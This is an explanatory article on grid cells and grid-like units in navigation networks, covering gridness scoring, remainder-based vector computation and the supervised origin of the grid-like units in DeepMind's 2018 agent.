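# Grid-like representations in reinforcement-learning navigation agents and their role in geometric inference

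## What are grid cells, and when is a unit in an artificial network called grid-like?

Grid cells are neurons in the mammalian brain that fire at regularly spaced locations as an animal moves about. Each cell's firing locations form a lattice of equilateral triangles across the area the animal explores. Grid cells lie in the entorhinal cortex, a region next to the hippocampus, and neuroscientists generally regard them as part of the system mammals use to track where they are. Some artificial neural networks that learn to navigate contain units with a similar pattern of activity. The best-known case is a simulated agent from DeepMind, which Banino, Barry and colleagues described in *Vector-based navigation using grid-like representations in artificial agents* (2018). They argued that its grid-like units helped it travel directly to a goal, including along routes it had never taken. Researchers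 still disagree about where such units come from and what they contribute.

### Neurons for place, direction and edges

Grid cells work alongside several other kinds of neuron. A place cell, found in the hippocampus, typically fires in one confined part of an environment, called its field. Different place cells have different fields, so the cells active at any moment indicate the animal's position. A head direction cell fires most when the animal's head points in a particular direction, wherever the animal is. A border cell fires along a wall or another edge. Bermudez-Contreras, Clark and Wilber (2020), in *The Neuroscience of Spatial Navigation and the Relationship to Artificial Intelligence*, treat all these cells as parts of one map-like representation of space, spread over several connected brain regions.

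Hafting, Fyhn and colleagues (2005) first reported grid cells in *Microstructure of a spatial map in the entorhinal cortex*. Earlier recordings had shown that entorhinal neurons fire in several separate places, but the enclosures were too small to reveal any regularity. Hafting and colleagues recorded from rats running in a circular enclosure two metres across and found that each grid cell's firing fields formed a triangular lattice. The distance between neighbouring fields ranged from 39 to 73 cm across cells, but varied by only about 3 cm within a single cell's lattice. When they enlarged the enclosure, a cell gained fields at the same density.

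Two further tests in the same study examined the roles of landmarks and the rat's own movement. When the experimenters turned a card on the wall by 90 degrees, the lattices of all 24 cells turned with it. The lattices also persisted with unchanged spacing after the experimenters switched off the lights, leaving the rat in total darkness, although in most cells the fields blurred or shifted a little. Landmarks therefore seem to set the position and orientation of the lattice, while something internal, most likely information about the rat's own movement, maintains it.

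Neighbouring grid cells share a spacing and an orientation, but their lattices sit at different offsets, so a small group of neighbours covers the entire floor. Spacing increases from the top of the region towards the bottom. Stensola, Stensola and colleagues (2012), in *The entorhinal grid map is discretized*, recorded 968 grid cells in 15 rats and found that it increases in steps rather than smoothly. The cells fall into modules, groups that have the same spacing and orientation. On average, each module's spacing was about 1.42 times that of the next finer one. A rat whose finest module repeats every 40 cm would have others at roughly 57, 81 and 115 cm. They found no more than four or five modules in any rat, but their electrodes covered at most about half of the region from top to bottom, and they estimated that the total was likely in the upper single digits.

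### Path integration and geometric inference

Path integration, which sailors call dead reckoning, means keeping track of one's position by adding up one's own movements. Animals can sense their movements through the balance organs of the inner ear, signals from muscles and joints, and the way the visual scene streams past. If a walker leaves home and goes 400 m east, 250 m north, 100 m west and 150 m north, the movements add up to a position 300 m east and 400 m north of home. Any error in measuring a movement stays in the total, so the walker needs a landmark now and then to correct it.

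In *If Grid Cells Are the Answer, What Is the Question?*, Dorrell and Whittington (2026) explain why a repeating lattice suits this task. With place cells, updating is simple because the active cell and a step north together determine which cell should fire next, but every position needs its own cell. Cells with several irregularly scattered fields would cover more ground, but the simple rule would no longer work, because the cell that should fire after a step north would differ from one field to another. Within a grid module, all cells have the same lattice at different offsets, so a step north from any field of one cell leads to a field of the same next cell, and one rule works everywhere. A single module cannot distinguish positions a whole lattice period apart, but the brain has several modules with different spacings, which together can resolve that ambiguity.

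Geometric inference means working out a direction, distance or route that one has never experienced from the spatial relations between known places. Everyday life supplies plenty of cases:

- **The straight way home.** The walker above has covered 900 m along a winding route. Reversing the sum gives a home that lies 300 m west and 400 m south, which is 500 m in a straight line over ground the walker may never have crossed.
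- **A shortcut.** Someone knows that the bakery is 600 m east of home and the station 800 m north of home. Subtracting one position from the other gives a direct line from bakery to station of 1,000 m, against 1,400 m by way of home.
- **A detour.** Roadworks close the usual street, and the walker picks an unfamiliar side street because it leads roughly towards the goal.

A subject can take a good route to a goal without using geometric inference. Bermudez-Contreras and colleagues list other ways of reaching a goal, such as heading for a visible cue or repeating a known sequence of turns. A walker who used the side street last week may remember it. A test for inference must therefore use a route the subject has never travelled and a goal it cannot see from the point of choice.

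### Networks, training and ablation

An artificial neural network consists of units. Each unit computes a number, its activity, from a weighted sum of the activities it receives, and training adjusts the weights. In a recurrent network, the activities from one time step also feed into the next. In a simple version, h(t) = f(W·h(t−1) + U·x(t)), where x(t) is the input at time t, h(t) is the list of unit activities, W and U are the weights, and f is a fixed function. Since h(t−1) depends on earlier inputs, the network can retain information about them. Path integration requires this information because the speed and heading at a single moment do not determine a position. The DeepMind agent uses a common type of recurrent network, the long short-term memory (LSTM), in which gates control how much of the old activity is kept at each step.

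Supervised learning trains a network on examples that come with the right answer. For path integration, an example might be a series of speeds and turns together with the true position at every step. The training procedure compares the network's output with the true position and changes the weights to reduce the error. Somebody has to supply those positions and decide what form they take, for instance a pair of coordinates or the activities of a set of simulated place cells.

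In reinforcement learning, an agent receives an observation and a reward, which is often zero, at each step and chooses an action. Training changes the agent's weights to increase the total of its future rewards, r(0) + γ·r(1) + γ²·r(2) and so on, where the discount γ is slightly below 1. Banino and colleagues set γ to 0.99, so a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37 per cent of an immediate one. Reward by itself does not include the agent's location, so any internal record of position has to develop because it helps the agent collect more reward. The DeepMind agent combined both kinds of learning, so we can't assume that everything inside it arose from reward.

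Ablating units means setting their activity to zero and measuring what changes. Banino and colleagues call this a "lesion", by analogy with brain damage. Silencing a large share of any network is likely to harm its performance, so the result means little without a comparison. The experimenter therefore also silences an equal number of other units, chosen at random or matched on some property, and compares the two drops in performance. A larger drop from the target units is evidence that the rest of the network relied on them more, but it does not establish what they were used for. If performance does not drop, the result is also hard to interpret, because the remaining units may carry the same information.

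### Calculating the gridness score

A unit in an artificial network counts as grid-like when the hexagonal regularity of its activity map exceeds a threshold. To make the map, researchers divide the environment into small square bins and average the unit's activity over the time the agent spends in each bin. For a neuron, the equivalent is the number of spikes in a bin divided by the time the animal spent there.

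The next step is to compute a spatial autocorrelogram, which makes repetition in the map easier to see. The researcher slides a copy of the map over the original and calculates the Pearson correlation between the overlapping parts. The correlation is 1 when the two rise and fall together exactly, around 0 when they are unrelated, and −1 when one rises exactly as the other falls. Repeating the calculation for every possible shift produces a new map. Its centre, where the shift is zero, always has the value 1. If the unit fires on a triangular lattice, six further peaks surround the centre at equal distances, 60 degrees apart.

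The researcher then cuts out a ring that contains those six peaks and leaves out the central one, turns the ring, and correlates the turned ring with the unturned one. A hexagonal pattern falls back onto itself after 60 and 120 degrees, whereas after 30, 90 and 150 degrees its peaks land in the gaps. Writing r60 for the correlation after a turn of 60 degrees, the score is

gridness = min(r60, r120) − max(r30, r90, r150).

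Here is the calculation for two maps, with invented correlations:

| Turn of the ring | Hexagonal map | Striped map |
|---|---|---|
| 30° | −0.40 | 0.45 |
| 60° | 0.80 | −0.30 |
| 90° | −0.35 | −0.60 |
| 120° | 0.80 | −0.30 |
| 150° | −0.40 | 0.45 |
| **Gridness** | **0.80 − (−0.35) = 1.15** | **−0.30 − 0.45 = −0.75** |

The autocorrelogram of a striped map is also striped. Rotating it by 30 degrees leaves the stripes partly aligned, and rotating it by 90 degrees sets them crosswise, so the correlations fall and rise again without the peaks at 60 and 120 degrees that raise the score. The values for 60 and 120 degrees are equal in both columns because every autocorrelogram looks the same after a 180-degree rotation. The 90-degree term also excludes square lattices, which match themselves after a 90-degree rotation and so have a high value subtracted.

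The score depends on the width of the ring. Banino and colleagues started with a radius of 8 bins, widened the ring two bins at a time up to 20, and kept the highest score. Keeping the highest score tends to raise the result even for maps with no real regularity, so a score slightly above zero is weak evidence that a unit is grid-like.

For this reason, they took their threshold from shuffled maps. An algorithm divided each unit's activity map into its separate fields, moved the peak of each field to a random position, and rebuilt the surrounding bins around it as closely as possible. The shuffled map therefore had much the same patches of activity as the original, but in a random arrangement. Banino and colleagues made 100 such maps for every unit, scored them in the same way as the originals, and set the threshold at the 95th percentile of these scores, which was 0.37. As a check, they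 also scored the units of 500 untrained networks. This gave a lower threshold, and they kept 0.37. In the invented example, the hexagonal map passes easily and the striped map fails. About one shuffled map in twenty also passes by construction, so in a layer of 500 units about 25 could qualify even if their fields were scattered at random. The number of units above the threshold is informative only when it clearly exceeds the number expected by chance.

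Banino and colleagues had similar measures for the other cell types. For borders, they calculated (b − c)/(b + c) for each of the four walls, where b is a unit's mean activity near the wall and c is its mean activity in the centre, and kept the highest value. A unit with an activity of 0.8 along the north wall and 0.2 in the centre would score 0.6. For direction, they treated the unit's activity at each heading as an arrow and averaged the arrows. The average is long if the unit is active mostly at one heading and close to zero if heading makes no difference. They classed a unit as directional if this length was above 0.47. A unit can pass more than one of these tests. Similarly, Dorrell and Whittington describe entorhinal cells in the brain that fire on a lattice of places, but only while the animal faces a particular way.

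Other researchers calculate gridness somewhat differently. In *Extracting grid cell characteristics from place cell inputs* (2016), Dordek, Soudry and colleagues subtract the average of the correlations at 30, 90 and 150 degrees from the average at 60 and 120, which would change the scores in the example to 1.18 and −0.40. Shuffling methods also vary. *Grid cells accurately track movement during path integration-based navigation* (2025), a study of live animals, shifted the position record in time relative to the spikes instead of shuffling the fields. It did this 500 times per cell, which gave each cell its own threshold. In *A grid score for individual spikes of grid cells* (2017), Weber and Sprekeler point out that the exact score depends on the parameters chosen at each stage. A threshold such as 0.37 therefore applies only to the procedure that produced it. Researchers still disagree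 about whether a high score identifies units that matter for navigation.

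## How could a repeating code give the direction and distance to a goal?

Theorists proposed a role for grid cells in geometric inference about ten years before the DeepMind agent appeared. They had to explain how a code that repeats every metre or so could guide an animal over much longer distances. Fiete, Burak and Brookings (2008), in *What Grid Cells Convey about Rat Location*, compared a module's activity to the remainder left after division. In a module with a period of 5 steps, the same cells fire at positions 3, 8, 13 and 18, because all four leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 5. Remainders from several modules with different periods can together identify the position, a scheme computer engineers call a residue number system.

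### A worked example in one dimension

Suppose an animal in a long corridor has three modules, with periods of 3, 4 and 5 steps. It stands at position 7 and remembers a goal at position 20.

| | Period 3 | Period 4 | Period 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position 7 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Goal 20 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Goal minus position | 1 | 1 | 3 |

Each column is subtracted separately. If a result is negative, adding the period brings it back into range, so in the column for period 4, 0 − 3 = −3 becomes −3 + 4 = 1.

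The displacement to the goal must therefore leave the remainders 1, 1 and 3. The numbers 1, 13, 25, 37 and 49 leave 1 when divided by either 3 or 4. Of these, only 13 leaves 3 when divided by 5, so the goal is 13 steps ahead. The next number that fits is 73. The periods share no common factor, so the whole code repeats only every 3 × 4 × 5 = 60 steps, although no module has a period longer than 5. With only the modules of period 3 and 4, the animal could not tell a displacement of 13 from one of 1 or 25.

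A formula gives the same answer without a search. If a, b and c are the three differences, then

d = (40a + 45b + 36c) mod 60.

The weight 40 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3 and no remainder when divided by 4 or 5. Each of the other two weights likewise leaves 1 when divided by its own period and nothing when divided by the other two periods. Here the weighted sum is 40 + 45 + 108 = 193, which leaves 13 when divided by 60.

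The animal can find the direction and distance from 7 to 20 without ever having walked between them. It needs the remainders at the goal, stored on an earlier visit, and the remainders at its current position, which path integration keeps up to date. Fiete and colleagues point out that this updating is easy because each module adds the movement to its own remainder, with no carrying between modules like the carrying between digits in decimal addition. For example, a step from 7 to 8 changes the remainders from (1, 3, 2) to (2, 0, 3).

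Direction on a line is the sign of the displacement. For an animal at 20 with a goal at 7, the differences in remainders are (2, 3, 2), which correspond to a displacement of 47. In a code that repeats after 60 steps, 47 steps forward has the same remainders as 13 steps back, so the animal can subtract 60 from any result above 30 to get a negative displacement. This works as long as no two places in the corridor are 30 or more steps apart. The code can therefore give signed displacements over only half the range in which it can identify positions.

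### Extending the calculation to a floor

In *Using Grid Cells for Navigation*, Bush, Barry and colleagues (2015) describe finding the direction and distance to a goal as the inverse of path integration, because the current and goal positions are known and the movement between them must be calculated. In two dimensions, they solve this separately along two lattice axes 60 degrees apart.

In one example, the modules have periods of 50, 30 and 20 cm, and the goal lies 75 cm away along one axis and 37.5 cm along another, 60 degrees from the first. The 75 cm displacement is 1.5 periods of the 50 cm module, 2.5 of the 30 cm module and 3.75 of the 20 cm module. Each module encodes only the fractional part, so the animal has 0.5, 0.5 and 0.75 to work with. Below 300 cm, only 75 cm fits all three. The fractions on the second axis are 0.75, 0.25 and 0.875, which fit only 37.5 cm in the same range.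 Together, the two displacements give a straight-line distance of about 99 cm, at about 19 degrees to the first axis.

In general, a displacement d and a module of period s satisfy

f + n = d/s,

where f is the fraction that the module registers and n is an unknown whole number of periods. The task is to find one d that gives a whole n in every module. Bush and colleagues show that this amounts to fitting a straight line through the origin: with f + n plotted against 1/s, the points for all modules fall on a line whose slope is d.

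They also simulated several circuits that could do this. In one, each "vector cell" responds to a particular set of differences between the present code and the goal's code, so whichever cell is active gives the displacement at once. Another simulates movement from the present position until the code matches the goal's, which takes longer for distant goals. Both recovered vectors accurately over large spaces. The vector cells need much more circuitry beyond the grid cells themselves, which an animal would have to develop or learn. The simulated movement uses mechanisms that already update the grid cells when the animal really moves.

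### The effect of noise

If the animal in the corridor misreads the first difference as 2 instead of 1, the remainders (2, 1, 3) give 53, or −7, so a goal 13 steps ahead seems to be 7 steps behind. In *Optimal configurations of spatial scale for grid cell firing*, Towse, Barry and colleagues (2014) distinguish small errors of precision from large errors like this one, which arise when a noisy reading matches the wrong repeat of the pattern.

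Noise also shortens the usable range. Fiete and colleagues give the example of three modules with periods of 6.3, 11.9 and 15.4 cm. The exact code does not repeat for more than 23 m, but if the animal can read each module only to within 1 cm, a place 108 cm away looks the same as the starting point. More modules restore the range. Fiete and colleagues calculated that twelve modules with periods from 30 to 74 cm, each readable to a fifth of its period, could identify positions along a line of about 2,000 m to within 6 cm.

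Spare range can also be used to correct errors. If the modules have periods of 15, 17, 19 and 22, and the animal never goes beyond position 250, any two modules are enough to determine its position. If one of the four is wrong, the readings conflict. Leaving out each module in turn identifies the wrong one, because the remaining three agree on a position within the range only when the wrong one is left out.

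Stemmler, Mathis and Herz (2015) propose a more cautious method in *Connecting multiple spatial scales to decode the population activity of grid cells*. The module with the longest period gives a rough position, and each finer module refines it. For example, with invented periods of 180, 120 and 80 cm and a goal 70 cm ahead, the coarsest module might give a noisy reading of 78 cm. The middle module allows −48, 72 or 192 cm, and 72 is the closest to 78. The finest allows −11, 69 or 149 cm, and 69 is the closest to 72, so the final estimate is 69 cm. Small misreadings produce small errors, provided that the longest period covers the environment. The same cells can serve any goal, because changing the goal only shifts the origin from which the vectors are measured.

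Stemmler and colleagues found that successive periods should differ by a factor of about 3/2, which is close to the ratio of 1.42 that Stensola and colleagues measured in rats. A factor of 2 makes the animal more likely to misjudge its position by half of the longest period. In Stemmler and colleagues' simulations, the remainder method could also extend the range well beyond the longest period, but it broke down when there were few cells or the cells fired at low rates.

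The two methods lead to different predictions about damage to the modules. If an animal refines its estimate from coarse to fine, silencing the finest module should only reduce precision, while silencing an intermediate one should cause large mistakes. If the animal instead uses remainders from modules of similar size, every module carries information about both long and short distances. Fiete and colleagues therefore expect that losing several modules, enough to exceed the spare capacity, would harm navigation equally at all distances.

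### What a place code supports

With a place code, an animal can compare the cells active at its position with those active at the goal, and move so that the two sets become more alike. Bush and colleagues explain that this works only as far as the fields overlap. If each field in the corridor is 5 steps wide, no cell active at 7 is also active at 20 or 50, so the animal cannot tell from this comparison which goal is nearer or in which direction either one lies. Larger fields extend the range, and researchers have recorded fields of about 10 m. A learned table could convert pairs of place cells into vectors, but place cells rearrange their fields between environments, so the animal would have to learn a new table in each one.

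A place code also needs many neurons to cover long distances. Fiete and colleagues estimate that covering an area 2,000 m on a side at a resolution of 6 cm would take about 10 billion idealised place cells, compared with about 50,000 grid cells. A rat's hippocampus has about a million neurons.

A place code does suit transition-based navigation, in which the animal reaches a goal by following remembered links between neighbouring places. If it has walked from the kitchen to the hall and, on another day, from the hall to the garden, it can join the two links into a new route without using distances or angles.

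The successor representation is a compact way to store what such links lead to. It is a table with a row for each starting place and a column for each place the agent may visit later. Each entry is the expected number of future visits, with later visits discounted:

M(s, g) = P₀ + γP₁ + γ²P₂ + …,

where Pₜ is the probability that an agent starting at s is at g after t steps. Suppose an agent always walks from A to B to C, where the trip ends, and γ is 0.9. The row for A is then 1, 0.9 and 0.81. With a reward of 1 at C, the value of being at A is 0.81. If the reward moves to B, the same row immediately gives 0.9. But if somebody opens a door straight from A to C, the correct entry for C rises to 0.9, and the table still holds 0.81 until the agent has learned about the new link.

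As Dorrell and Whittington recount, Stachenfeld, Botvinick and Gershman argued that the hippocampus stores a successor representation and that grid cells correspond to repeating patterns derived mathematically from it. Dorrell and Whittington find that these patterns match grid cells poorly, since many are stripes or shapeless blobs and each derived module has only two cells. Even so, the proposal shows that a lattice-like map need not come from a system for computing vectors.

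More recent work suggests that place codes may be less limited than they seemed. In *Place Cells as Proximity-Preserving Embeddings*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained simulated place cells so that the overlap between the codes for two places matched how likely a random walker was to get from one to the other in a given number of steps, from 2 to 2,048. At each move, their agent used whichever walk length gave the clearest signal towards the goal. Long walks produce broad fields, which avoids the problem of zero overlap. Zhao and colleagues report that the resulting paths are smooth and do not get stuck behind obstacles, and that the method predicts shortcuts. However, they calculated the random walks from a complete list of possible steps between neighbouring points, which took account of the obstacles, so every step in a new shortcut was already on the list.

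### Tasks that separate the two theories

Suppose an agent is in a room and its goal is 3 m due east, behind a wall. The only route it knows leads south through two other rooms and is 9 m long.

If nothing changes, the agent should take the 9 m route whichever kind of navigation it uses. A vector pointing east would not help, because the grid-cell code contains no information about obstacles, as Stemmler and colleagues note. Good performance in a familiar maze is therefore not evidence that the agent uses vectors. Neither is a straight path across an open floor that the agent has already explored thoroughly, because short remembered links can add up to a nearly straight line.

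Now suppose a door opens in the east wall. An agent that computes a vector to the goal has a reason to go through it at the first opportunity, while an agent with a stored successor representation should keep going south until it has learned where the door leads. However, an agent that can see a familiar room through the door can add one link to its memory and replan without any geometry. The agent may also simply prefer open doors. The experimenter should therefore hide what lies beyond the door, score only the first choice, and check that the choice changes when the goal is somewhere else.

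Unvisited ground is a stronger test because the agent has no remembered links across it. Mistakes can also be informative. If the new door leads to a dead end, an agent following a vector should still tend to go in, whereas an agent relying on remembered links has no reason to. Distance also matters. Fiete and colleagues point out that over distances shorter than the lattice periods, nearby places have similar grid-cell codes, so an animal could get home by comparing codes directly. Only a longer trip requires it to combine the modules.

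Banino and colleagues tested their agent with newly opened doors and reported that it took the resulting shortcuts. An agent can also combine strategies, using a vector to choose a general direction and memory to get round walls.

### Is a grid code necessary?

The theory shows that a grid-cell code is sufficient for computing vectors, given a suitable circuit to read it, but not that the code is necessary. Plain coordinates would be simpler, because an agent could subtract its own position from the goal's, as in the example of the bakery and the station. The case for a grid code depends on the limited precision of neurons. Resolving 6 cm in 2,000 m means distinguishing more than 30,000 levels, far too many for the firing rate of one noisy cell. A unit in an artificial network can hold a number much more precisely, so this argument applies to such a network only if training makes its units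 similarly noisy.

The hexagonal pattern is not essential. Bush and colleagues observe that cells active in parallel stripes could replace grid cells in their calculations, because each one encodes position along a single axis as a fraction of a period. A network with band-like units and no grid-like ones could therefore compute the same vectors.

Banino and colleagues designed their agent around this theory. They gave its policy network, the recurrent part that chooses actions, both the current grid code and the goal grid code, stored when the agent last reached the goal. They expected the policy network to work out the vector by comparing the two. Their "grid code" is the activity of a whole layer, including units that are not grid-like, so the policy network could have used those units instead. They also built an agent with a place code for comparison, because theorists did not think place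 cells could support vectors over long distances. That comparison can show whether one code works better than the other in this agent, but it does not test plain coordinates.

Supplying a grid code also does not ensure that a trained network will use it to compute vectors. Distance is hard to read from the code. In the corridor, positions 7 and 47 are 40 steps apart, but their codes, (1, 3, 2) and (2, 3, 2), differ by only one step in one module. Fiete and colleagues conclude that no simple weighted sum of grid-cell activity can give distance over long ranges. A policy network has the nonlinear units needed for the calculation, but it would have to learn the calculation from reward.

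A network might memorise which way to go for each combination of position and goal in its training, which would be easier than computing the vector between them. To do this, it could treat each pattern in the code merely as a label for a place, a reading that Fiete and colleagues contrast with a metric one. An experimenter could distinguish the two by shifting the position and the goal by the same amount, to a pair of places that never appeared together in training. If the network computes vectors, and no walls intervene, it should output the same heading as before.

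## Where did the grid-like units in the 2018 DeepMind agent come from?

The grid-like units in the DeepMind agent came from supervised training on position, not from reward. Banino and colleagues first trained a separate network only on path integration, and grid-like units developed in it without any goal or reward. They then built a network of almost the same design into an agent. This second network also learned from position targets, while reward trained the part of the agent that chose actions.

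### The stand-alone network

The stand-alone network had to estimate a simulated rat's position from its movements. The rat wandered around an empty square arena, 2.2 m on each side, for 15 seconds at a time. Its path came from an earlier model of rodent movement, which slowed the rat down and turned it away when it came within 3 cm of a wall. At every step, the network received only the rat's forward speed and the sine and cosine of its angular velocity (how fast it was turning).

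These numbers fed an LSTM of 128 units, which fed a linear layer of 512 units, each computing only a weighted sum of its inputs. The linear layer fed two sets of output units, one for place and one for head direction. Banino and colleagues looked for grid-like units in the linear layer. During training they applied dropout to this layer, silencing a random half of its units at each time step so that the output units could not depend on any particular one.

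Path integration gives only the change in position, so the network also needed a starting point. Banino and colleagues set the LSTM's initial state from the true place and head direction at the start of each trajectory, and after that the network received only velocities.

They supplied the right answers in the form of simulated place cells and head direction cells. As a biological parallel, they pointed out that both kinds of cell appear in young rats before mature grid cells do. They scattered the centres of 256 place cells at random over the arena and kept them there throughout training. For a rat at position x, the target activity of place cell i was

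cᵢ = exp(−‖x − μᵢ‖² / 2σ²) / Σⱼ exp(−‖x − μⱼ‖² / 2σ²),

where μᵢ is the cell's centre and σ is the width of its field. The division makes the 256 activities add up to 1.

The supplement by Banino and colleagues lists a width of 1 cm for the place cells. This is narrow for the arena, where 256 evenly spaced centres would be about 14 cm apart. If the nearest centre is 5 cm from the rat and the next nearest is 8 cm away, the nearest cell's activity is almost exactly 1 and the next cell's is about 3 in a billion. The place target therefore does little more than identify the nearest centre. Twelve head direction cells, each with its own preferred heading, provided a similar but smoother target.

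The network's two sets of outputs, y for place and z for head direction, also each add up to 1. Training adjusted the weights to reduce the loss

L = −Σᵢ cᵢ log yᵢ − Σⱼ hⱼ log zⱼ,

where h is the target for head direction. This is a cross-entropy loss, which is high when the network assigns a low value to a cell that should be active. Suppose that only one place cell should be active. If the network gives it 0.5, the place term is −ln 0.5, or about 0.69. If the network gives it 0.01, the term rises to 4.61. A network that spreads its outputs evenly over all 256 place cells and all 12 head direction cells has a total loss of ln 256 + ln 12, or about 8.03. The formula contains no reward and no goal, and it does not explicitly ask for a repeating pattern.

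Training reduces the loss by using its gradient, a list of how much the loss would change if each weight changed slightly. Banino and colleagues made 300,000 updates, each from ten trajectories of 100 steps, with a very low learning rate of 10⁻⁵. They also clipped the gradient for the weights between the linear layer and the outputs, limiting each entry to between −10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁵. These settings mattered when other researchers ran the code.

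### What developed in the linear layer

After a 15-second trajectory, the trained network's position estimate was off by 16 cm on average, compared with 91 cm for an untrained network. Banino and colleagues found that 129 of the 512 linear units (25.2 per cent) exceeded the gridness threshold of 0.37, about five times the number expected by chance. The journal's reporting form printed with the paper gives the threshold as the 99th percentile of the shuffled scores instead of the 95th, but 129 is well above chance in either case.

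The grid-like units had spacings from 28 to 115 cm, with a mean of 66 cm. To test whether these fell into groups, Banino and colleagues fitted the distribution with one to eight bell curves, using a criterion that penalises extra curves. Three curves fitted best, centred on 47, 70 and 106 cm. The ratio between neighbouring centres is about 1.5, close to the average ratio of 1.42 between neighbouring modules in rats.

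The group with the widest spacing is the least certain because few of its fields fit in the arena. A triangular lattice with a spacing of 106 cm has roughly one field per square metre, so an arena of 4.84 square metres holds about five. At a spacing of 47 cm, the same arena holds about 25, so the pattern's regularity is much easier to judge. The grouping also changed with the shape of the arena. When Banino and colleagues trained a network in a circular arena 2.2 m across, they found 56 grid-like units, which fitted best into two groups with spacings of 58 and 96 cm. They report the 56 units as 21.9 per cent of the linear layer, which implies that the layer had 256 units rather than 512.

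Grid-like units were a minority in the linear layer. In the square arena, about 10 per cent of the units responded to head direction, about 9 per cent were active along walls, and a few resembled place cells. Fourteen of the grid-like units also responded to direction. The maps of the grid-like units changed little during the last third of training, but those of the directional units were not stable.

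Banino and colleagues retrained the network 100 times with different initial weights and different place and head direction targets. Grid-like units appeared every time, making up 23 per cent of the layer on average, with a standard deviation of 2.8 percentage points. The result is therefore robust to these random starting conditions. All 100 runs used the same training settings, however, so they do not show whether it depends on the learning rate, clipping or field width.

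When Banino and colleagues trained the network without dropout, the maps of its 512 linear units showed none of the regular periodic pattern seen with dropout. They concluded that regularisation, meaning measures such as dropout that keep a network from fitting its training data too closely, was critical. Training this network on path integration was therefore not enough by itself to produce grid-like units.

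There is also some doubt about how grid-like the units were. Dorrell and Whittington describe them as "somewhat griddy" and mention a concern in the literature that low-pass filtered noise (random values smoothed to remove fine detail) looks just as grid-like. The shuffled maps do not fully answer this concern, because smoothing can leave patches of activity at fairly even distances, and moving each patch to a random place destroys that evenness.

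### How the agent was put together

The agent navigated a three-dimensional game environment from a first-person view. In the simplest task, it had to find an unmarked goal in a square arena 2.5 m on each side. Each time the agent reached the goal, it received 10 points and restarted from a random new location. The goal moved after each episode of 5,400 steps, or 90 seconds.

Banino and colleagues built the agent from three networks. One of them, the vision module, takes the camera image and predicts the activity of the simulated place and head direction cells. It has four convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters across the whole image, followed by a layer of 256 units.

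Like the stand-alone network, the agent's path-integration network has an LSTM and a linear layer with dropout, but its linear layer has 256 units. Its velocity inputs are noisy and include sideways movement, because the agent can move in a direction it is not facing. The network receives the vision module's predictions on about 5 per cent of steps, rather than the true starting position. It has to learn to use these predictions to correct its estimate of the agent's position and to find that position again each time the agent is moved to a new location. Banino and colleagues compare this to an animal that occasionally notices a landmark.

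Under these harder conditions, the path-integration network's average error after 15 seconds was 12 cm, compared with 88 cm without training. In the square arena, about 55 of its 256 linear units (21.4 per cent) were grid-like, compared with about 13 expected by chance.

The policy network chooses the actions. It processes the camera image with convolutional layers that share no weights with the vision module. A 256-unit LSTM combines their output with the latest reward, the previous action, the current grid code and the goal grid code. The goal grid code is all zeros until the agent first finds the goal in an episode.

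Banino and colleagues trained the policy network with A3C (asynchronous advantage actor–critic), an established reinforcement learning algorithm. The network has two outputs for this purpose. The "actor" gives a probability for each of six actions, and the "critic" estimates the discounted future reward from the present situation. After a further n steps, the algorithm compares the critic's estimate with what followed,

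R = r(0) + γ·r(1) + … + γⁿ⁻¹·r(n−1) + γⁿ·V,

where V is the critic's new estimate at the end of those steps. Suppose that the agent reaches the goal 50 steps later. With γ at 0.99 and any later rewards left aside, the 10 points are worth 10 × 0.99⁵⁰, or about 6. If the critic had estimated 4, the outcome was better than expected, so the algorithm makes the actions that led there more likely and raises the estimate. Another term in the loss encourages varied actions, which keeps the agent exploring. Thirty-two copies of the learner ran in parallel, and each experiment lasted a billion environment steps.

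### Reward and position trained different networks

The three networks operated together but learned from different signals:

| Network | Inputs | Training signal |
|---|---|---|
| Vision module | Camera image | Error in predicted place and head direction activity |
| Path-integration network | Noisy velocities; the vision module's predictions on about 5% of steps | Error in predicted place and head direction activity |
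| Policy network | Camera image, latest reward, previous action, current and goal grid codes | Reward, through A3C |

Banino and colleagues did not use reward to train the path-integration network, which they call the grid network. They report "no gradient sharing" between this network, the actor–critic learners and the vision module, so the reward-based gradient stopped at the grid code. The policy network could learn to use the grid code as an input, like the camera image, but could not alter it. In many deep reinforcement learning systems, the reward-based loss trains everything that contributes to the choice of action. The gradient would then run back from the policy network through the grid code and change the path-integration network's weights to increase reward.

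Reward still had an indirect influence, because the policy network controlled where the agent went. The agent's images and velocities were saved in a shared store of up to 20 million steps, and the vision module and the path-integration network trained on random samples from it. An agent that had learned to head straight for goals would save different paths from one that wandered. Reward could therefore affect which movements the path-integration network trained on, but not what it was trained to predict.

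The stand-alone network shows that grid-like units can form without this indirect influence. Its trajectories came from a fixed model of a wandering rat, with no policy or reward involved, and 25.2 per cent of its units were grid-like, compared with 21.4 per cent in the agent. The two networks differ in size, inputs and settings, so this small gap is not reliable evidence of the policy's effect.

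The separation also affects comparisons with other agents. Banino and colleagues point out that the two agents with external memory in their study learned only from reward, without the supervised training that the grid cell agent had. The plain A3C agent had no supervised training either. If the grid cell agent reached more goals than these three, the advantage could come from having learned about position, whether or not the resulting units were grid-like. The agents with a place code are a better comparison because they also had information about position.

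The 2018 result is not evidence that an agent will develop grid-like units because they help it collect reward. The units' origin doesn't make them less useful to the agent, since a policy network trained on reward could still learn to rely on a code that did not come from training on reward.

### How later papers describe the training

Some later accounts don't make clear that the policy network and the grid-like units were trained differently. *Goal-directed navigation in humans and deep reinforcement learning agents* (Lan, Hunt and Summerfield, 2025) mentions in its introduction that researchers have found grid-like units in deep networks that learned shortcuts "to maximize reward". This is true of the agent as a whole, since its policy network did learn from reward, but a reader could easily conclude that the grid-like units did too.

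In their 2026 review, Dorrell and Whittington correctly group the DeepMind work with networks trained to path-integrate, but they write that the team "trained a large reinforcement learning model" and found the units in one of its layers. The experimenters provided a place code as the training target, yet Bermudez-Contreras and colleagues cite the agent as an example of deep reinforcement learning in which the spatial representations come from interaction with the environment "instead of provided by the experimenter". The trajectories were simulated, although the same review mentions trajectories from real rodents.

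The original publications may have contributed to the confusion. Banino and colleagues describe learning complex control policies "end-to-end from a sparse reward", a phrase that fits the policy network but not the path-integration network. DeepMind's announcement, *Navigating with grid-like representations in artificial agents* (Banino, Kumaran and colleagues, 2018), says that grid-like representations "spontaneously emerged", though it makes clear that this happened in a network trained to localise itself, before the team combined that network with a larger one and trained the agent by reinforcement learning. The announcement does not mention the place cell targets or dropout.

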